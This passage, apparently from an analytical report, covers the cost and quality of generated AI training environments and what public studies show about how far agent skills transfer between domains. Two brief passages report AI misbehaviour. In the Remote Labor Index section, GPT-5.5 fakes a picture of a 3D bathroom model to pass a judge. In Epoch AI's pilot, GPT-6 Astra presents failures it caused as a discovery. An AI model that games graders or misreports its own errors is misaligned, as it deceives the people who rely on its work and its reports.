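These figures exclude the researchers' time, and the *CrossEnv* figure also excludes writing and checking the final tasks. About 17% of the *GUI-GENESIS* environments failed the system's own checks, but its developers kept them so that they could compare training in the generated environments with training on the same tasks in real applications.

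Labs pay $20,000 for a website copy, about 35,000 times what Wang and colleagues paid per environment. But the cheaper environments have no pages or buttons, so they can't replace a website copy for training a model to use a browser.

Chinese labs, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, also generate environments. For AgentScaler, Alibaba's Tongyi lab sorted more than 30,000 software interfaces into over 1,000 domains. Wang and colleagues note that neither company released its pipeline or its environments, which makes their costs hard to estimate.

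### Bugs, easy tasks and leaks

A low price is little use if the environments don't work, and one of Barber and Denain's informants had already complained about buggy AI-built website copies. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of their environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of the environments and classed 14.0% of the tasks as impossible because of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and classed 11.5% of the tasks as impossible. Both models classed about half of the tasks in *EnvScaler*'s environments as impossible.

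Many bugs affect only rarely used functions, and environment errors stayed at around 4% during Wang and colleagues' training runs. Their 8-billion-parameter model still improved from 53.8% to 65.9% on BFCLv3, but it gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest. Cheap environments may therefore be least useful for the difficult work that labs pay most for.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports that a small model trained on verified website environments did better on outside tests than models trained on unverified ones. Verifying each environment took 18 minutes on average.

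Free tasks can also be too easy for a leading model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, solved 62.6% of Wang and colleagues' tasks. That is close to the 70% at which one of Barber and Denain's informants would discard a task. Newer models would probably find most of these tasks too easy to learn much from.

Anything on a public hub can also leak into labs' pretraining data, as the bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified did. Many hub entries are also benchmarks, and if a lab trained on them, its scores would be a poorer guide to its model's general ability. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that most generation systems check only roughly for overlap with benchmarks.

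### What vendors still do by hand

Vendors also use AI heavily, but they describe human judgment as the expensive part. At Mechanize, engineers mostly direct coding agents instead of writing code themselves. A task still takes one engineer about a week, mostly spent making the grader fair and reliable. Even if all of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff made tasks for 50 weeks a year, they would produce only about 1,750.

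Foody drew a similar distinction in the Sequoia Capital talk. He said models can do much of the work of filling an environment with documents and messages, but people usually have to write the tasks and graders. A model asked to list its own likely mistakes might get half of them wrong, which would make the scores too noisy for training. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, and the total was growing faster. Mercor benefits if customers believe experts are essential, but Mechanize's account of its own work supports the same view.

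Foody made exceptions for some coding tasks and for cybersecurity, where one model can attack a system while another defends it. He also said a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger model writes. Wang and colleagues did this, using GPT-5 to write tasks for models with at most 14 billion parameters. A lab training the best model in the world has no stronger model to write its tasks, so its costs may fall much less than theirs did.

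Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. This suggests models do much of its work, although the salary figure presumably excludes the contractors who write most of the tasks.

A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. If generating a task costs *g*, having an expert review it costs *h*, and a share *y* of the tasks pass, each usable task costs

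$$\frac{g+h}{y}$$

Suppose a model writes a task for 6 cents, an expert paid $150 an hour reviews it for half an hour, and half of the tasks pass. Each usable task then costs about $150. Making generation free would save 12 cents per usable task, while cutting the review to six minutes would lower the cost to about $30. This example is hypothetical, but it suggests that prices will depend mainly on how much of the review models can take over.

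### Why labs still buy

A lab that pays $2,000 for a task when it could download thousands for free must want something the free ones lack. Coding is the best example. Developers can generate coding tasks automatically in many ways, yet Kourabi and Patel found that code was still in the highest demand in January 2026. The buyers presumably wanted harder tasks with better graders, which a lab would want whether it expected broad or narrow transfer.

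Some labs are also paying for secrecy. Foody said much of Mercor's business is custom data, made by teams that work for only one customer. But Mercor has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets it sells to several customers. He said newer labs generally prefer these, so price evidently matters more to them than secrecy.

Rare domains are a third reason. Wang and colleagues began with popular websites, and a model can imitate an online shop because its training data describes so many of them. That data contains much less about how a particular hospital schedules its operating theatres. Labs also buy a great deal of practice in common software. If they mainly bought environments for specialised work like hospital scheduling, that would be some evidence that they didn't expect practice in common software to be enough.

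Falling prices would make total spending even harder to interpret, because spending could rise or fall with no change in how well models transfer skills. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, for $10 million. If the price falls to $100, the lab would spend $5 million on 50,000 tasks or $20 million on 200,000.

Vendor revenue had not fallen by mid-2026. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* reports that Mercor's annualised revenue had doubled in four months. If labs later generate more environments themselves, vendors' sales could collapse even as labs train on more environments than before.

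## What direct tests of transfer have found

An experiment can settle how well a lab's models transfer skills, but the lab's orders for environments can't. Researchers train a model on one kind of work and measure its score on another kind before and after. If transfer is narrow, the score on the untrained work should barely change. It can also fall, because changing the weights to improve one skill can damage others. Public experiments have shown some transfer between similar tasks, much less between different kinds of work, and a surprising number of falls in score.

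### From code and search to other software

DeepSeek ran the test most relevant to what a lab should buy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes taking the model after supervised fine-tuning, before any RL, and training it only on the general tasks in 1,827 environments that DeepSeek generated. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, on a meal budget that depends on the hotel's price. The model can look up hotels and restaurants only by calling that environment's own functions.

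DeepSeek then tested the model on three public benchmarks whose environments and tools had not appeared in its RL training. τ²-bench puts the model in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test whether it can operate external software, such as GitHub, through a common interface. Training on the general tasks substantially improved all three scores. An earlier release, V3.2-Exp, had RL only on code and search, and that training didn't improve the scores.

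This result counts against the hope that training on code will improve a model's performance on other tasks. Code and search made up 88% of the agent tasks in V3.2's full training, and leading labs buy more coding environments than any other kind. If neither code nor search helps a model handle an airline's bookings, a lab that wants to sell customer service agents has to train on tasks closer to customer service.

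Training on the general tasks did help with unfamiliar software, but the new tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. A model planning a trip and a model refunding a shopper both have to pick a function, read what it returns and follow a list of rules. Because both tasks use the same skill in different software, the result doesn't show that training a model on travel would make it better at accounting.

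DeepSeek's result also has two possible explanations: the general tasks came from far more environments than most training sets have, and they resembled the tests more closely than code and search did. To separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance, DeepSeek would need another run with the same number of function-calling tasks from only a few environments. V3.2-Exp was also a separate release, so it may have differed from the other model in more than its RL tasks.

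The tasks' difficulty may also have mattered. On a sample of 50 tasks, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34% and GPT-5 62%. Most cheaply generated tasks are much easier than these, so another developer might not get the same benefit from 1,827 environments of its own.

### When practice lowers other scores

Researchers at Meta ran a stricter test, in which they trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* describes four text environments:

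- **WebShop**, where the model finds a product that matches a shopper's request;
- **Sokoban**, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck;
- **ALFWorld**, a simulated home with chores such as fetching an apple from the fridge;
- **SciWorld**, a simulated laboratory with similar but harder tasks.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the researchers gave it some supervised fine-tuning before RL. They repeated each RL run three times and averaged the success rates:

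| RL training | WebShop | Sokoban | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| WebShop | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| ALFWorld | 30.5% | 9.8% | **82.5%** | 10.0% |
| SciWorld | 35.8% | 12.0% | 19.8% | **38.2%** |

The model gained 36 points on average in the environment where it trained. All 12 of the other scores fell, by an average of about 4 points. (The researchers give two figures for WebShop after ALFWorld training, 30.5% and 17.8%, but it fell either way.)

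The largest drop in the table was on SciWorld after training on ALFWorld, even though the two have more in common than any other pair. Practice at moving objects around a home made the model worse at moving them around a laboratory. Training on Sokoban, which resembles neither, lowered its SciWorld score less. The researchers concluded that realism was not the main factor. Training seemed to preserve other skills better in environments that gave the model more information to sort through and required longer plans.

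The researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive because it comes from only four environments. If it holds for larger models, a lab that cared only about transfer should be willing to buy abstract puzzles and shouldn't pay much extra for a faithful copy of Slack. The labs do pay for faithful copies, which suggests that they want skill at the software itself, though they may also expect some transfer.

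The researchers then added irrelevant text, such as a note that a wall was blue, to what the model saw in about half of its rollouts. After WebShop training with this change, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%, which was higher than its score before RL. Its WebShop score was only one point lower than without the change. In the other two environments, the model still did worse than before RL, but the losses were smaller. So one purchased environment can produce different amounts of transfer depending on how the lab uses it, and an outsider who only counts environments would miss this.

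Another comparison suggests a reason to buy environments that the four views mostly leave out, which is to preserve skills a model already has. The researchers also trained a version of the model that had skipped the fine-tuning on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. After RL in Sokoban, that version lost 56% of its success rate in WebShop, while the fine-tuned one lost only 11%. The fine-tuning had protected the skills it covered, but it made skill at Sokoban, which it didn't cover, easier to lose. WebShop training cut the fine-tuned model's success in Sokoban by 36% but barely changed the other version's. A lab might therefore keep training its model on Excel, even if the model was already good at it, to preserve that skill during training on other tasks.

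Labs train their models in many environments at once, so these losses are probably larger than any a lab would see. A model trained on shopping, chores and puzzles in the same run has to keep the habits that work in all three. The experiment is better evidence that narrow training is harmful than that varied training fails.

### Which subjects benefit from practice elsewhere

Transfer also depends on what the model already knows about a subject it hasn't practised. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected RL problems in six domains: maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They trained the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and measured how training in one domain affected performance in the others.

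The model readily improved at maths, code and science when it was trained on other domains. Models see these three domains most often in pretraining, which Cheng and colleagues think made the ability easier to draw out, even with training data from another domain. Logic, simulation and tables improved less.

This distinction matters for office work. The web is full of instructions for Excel, so a model might improve at Excel after practising other software, for the same reason that maths improves after practice in code. The web has no such material on an insurer's private claims system. If Cheng and colleagues are right about the cause, labs most need environments for software that few people have written about, and could rely more on transfer for popular programs. Yet they buy a lot of practice in popular programs, possibly because a model with some skill at Excel can still be too unreliable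 to sell.

They also found that filtering problems by difficulty improved performance within a domain but harmed transfer to others. Buyers already filter this way when they ask for tasks with pass rates between about 2% and 70%. The usual way of getting the most from each task may therefore reduce transfer, and a lab's own filter could partly explain any poor transfer it sees.

The training method also affects transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) took more than 20 open models that did very well on maths benchmarks and tested them on coding, science questions, logic and agent planning, along with tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. They used an index to measure how much of each model's improvement in maths carried over. Some models had improved on the other tasks,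 while others had not.

The Meta researchers summarize this work as showing that RL preserved more general ability than supervised fine-tuning. This makes it harder to infer anything from sales, because labs use purchased tasks for both methods and vendors often can't tell which one a lab is using. An order for maths tasks could lead to broad improvement at one lab and almost none at another.

However, the 20 finished models came from different developers and differed in many ways besides their maths training, so a model that seems to transfer well may simply have had more varied data. Maths is also a long way from most of what labs now want, and neither study tested whether maths training helps a model use, for example, a payroll program.

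### Training across 612 occupations

Few studies have tried training on office work at the scale labs might use. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations. The largest of the five earlier collections they compare it with has about 22,000. A typical task comes with four reference files and asks for a document, such as a workbook comparing suppliers.

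The training was supervised fine-tuning, not RL. A stronger teacher model attempted each task, taking 57 turns on average, and smaller models learned to imitate it. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work on OpenAI's GDPval tasks, a model with 35 billion parameters rose from 879 to 1565 Elo. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 98% of comparisons with the original. Models of all three sizes improved on all four benchmarks of professional work.

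The models did better on tests they hadn't trained on, which looks like transfer, but they may have learned each occupation separately. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and a collection that covers 612 probably includes most or all of them. A test of transfer between occupations would leave one of the collection's 23 major groups, such as healthcare or law, out of training and measure how much the model still improved at that group's work.

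Other results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that the number of occupations only partly explains the gains. Using a stronger teacher on the same tasks added 235 Elo, while planning the tasks more carefully and repairing their flaws added 81. Larger models also gained more from extra tasks. A lab that sees a big improvement after changing vendors could therefore credit the new vendor's variety when the cause was better demonstrations.

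The closest thing to a test of transfer between occupations still comes from Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet model. Its gains varied widely between professions, even though all the work was in Excel.

### Paid freelance projects

Finished models from the leading labs have had far more training than any of these and have improved quickly at varied paid work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects where they judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

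| Date | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), works out to about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six a year earlier.

Training doesn't account for all of this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the agents also had better software around them. They could operate more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized their work and sent it back until it passed. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Still, Anthropic's November table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the model itself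 matters a great deal.

Most of the projects are private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised answers, but they could have been trained on similar work. Labs have been spending more on photography, music and design, and training in those fields would help with many of the projects. Buying one $1 million environment for each of the 23 fields would cost $23 million, which Anthropic could have paid out of its 2025 budget for environments if Wing's estimate is right.

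One argument for transfer is that this work is hard to grade automatically, so labs may have had trouble using it for RL. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but faked a picture of it with an image generator, which a judge can catch only by opening the model file. A lab that trained a model against this judge might well teach it to fake pictures.

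But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and RL depends mostly on ranking. In GRPO, a judge that scores every rollout 10 points too high produces the same advantages as an accurate one. So a judge that inflates scores wouldn't necessarily stop labs from training on such work, though this doesn't prove they could, because telling apart several attempts by one model is harder than ranking different models.

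Models do worse on METR's software tasks as the work gets longer, but on the Remote Labor Index they did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished some digital art in minutes but couldn't transcribe music. We would expect this unevenness if models were good mainly at what they had practised, but weak audio processing or poor control of professional software could also produce it.

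### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that vendors are unlikely to have copied. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as if an employee had submitted them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks and six models.

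Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand a task to a model only if it met 100% of the criteria, and none of the work was good enough to use without changes. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

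In another task, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still made a cluttered graphic. This task comes closest to testing on-the-job learning, the farthest distance of transfer, because the model had to learn a local style from material it received during the task. Patel expects this kind of failure. But a single graphic isn't enough to determine whether Fable 5.1 failed to learn the style or understood it but lacked the skill to design a clean graphic in any style.

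Hong's November round had the same outcome with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of tasks makes this result look slightly worse than it is. Before the October round, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

An AI model could do well on the Remote Labor Index and still fail at work inside Epoch AI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the index as one of three benchmarks whose tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer's brief contains most of what the freelancer needs, while an employee often has to work out what the task is when much of the relevant context isn't written down.

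### Why the scores fit either explanation

A high score on varied work could come from broad transfer or from wide coverage. Suppose a share *c* of the projects in a test resemble the model's training. The model succeeds at a rate *a* on those and at a rate *b* on the rest. Its score is

$$S = ca + (1-c)b$$

Transfer determines *b*, but the test reports only *S*. If the model succeeds on 75% of familiar projects, each row below gives Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%:

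| Projects that resemble training | Success on those | Success on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 38% |
| 30% | 75% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 8% |

In the top row, the model is good at tasks it wasn't trained on, so its developer could buy fewer environments. The bottom row describes a model that is nearly useless outside its training, and its developer needs more of them. Anthropic knows roughly which row is right because it knows what Fable 5.2 trained on, but nobody outside the company can work it out from the score.

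The low results at Epoch AI also don't settle how well skills transfer. Skills may transfer poorly to unfamiliar work, or these tasks may need judgment that no amount of current training produces. In the second case, a model could fail even if everything it had learned transferred.

Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. This could be transfer from planning in other environments, since few business customers pay for games and labs therefore have less reason to train on them. But games are easy to grade, which makes them attractive for RL, so a lab may have trained on this one or something very similar.

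### Small models, short runs and secret data

The controlled studies avoid this problem because the researchers chose the training tasks themselves, but they mostly used models much weaker than the ones labs sell. Meta's model had 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Cheng and colleagues trained had 32 billion. If transfer depends on what a model learned in pretraining, as their results suggest, a leading lab's model may transfer better because it should have learned more.

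The training was also short. Meta's runs lasted 150 steps, while DeepSeek spent more than 10% of its pretraining budget on RL for V3.2. Longer training wouldn't necessarily help, though. When the Meta researchers doubled the length of the Sokoban run, the model's gain in Sokoban rose from about 36 points to 68, but it ranked slightly lower in the other environments. The extra Sokoban training seems to have slightly hurt performance elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show whether longer training on a thousand environments would do the same.

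Written reasoning may also affect transfer. The Meta researchers found that letting the model think step by step was important for preserving skills in unfamiliar environments, even though it didn't always help in the familiar one. DeepSeek switched this reasoning off for its run on general tasks so that it wouldn't affect the result. Its finished model reasons at length, so it might transfer better than the experiment suggests.

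Even in a controlled study, researchers can't be sure that the held-out tests are new to the model. Those who start from Qwen or Llama know what training they added, but the original developers have not published all the earlier training data. If Alibaba had already trained Qwen on many maths problems, a little training on code could bring out that skill and look like transfer from code to maths. The leading labs can check for this in their own models. They can also test transfer at full scale by removing every audio environment from a training run and measuring how well the model does on audio projects.
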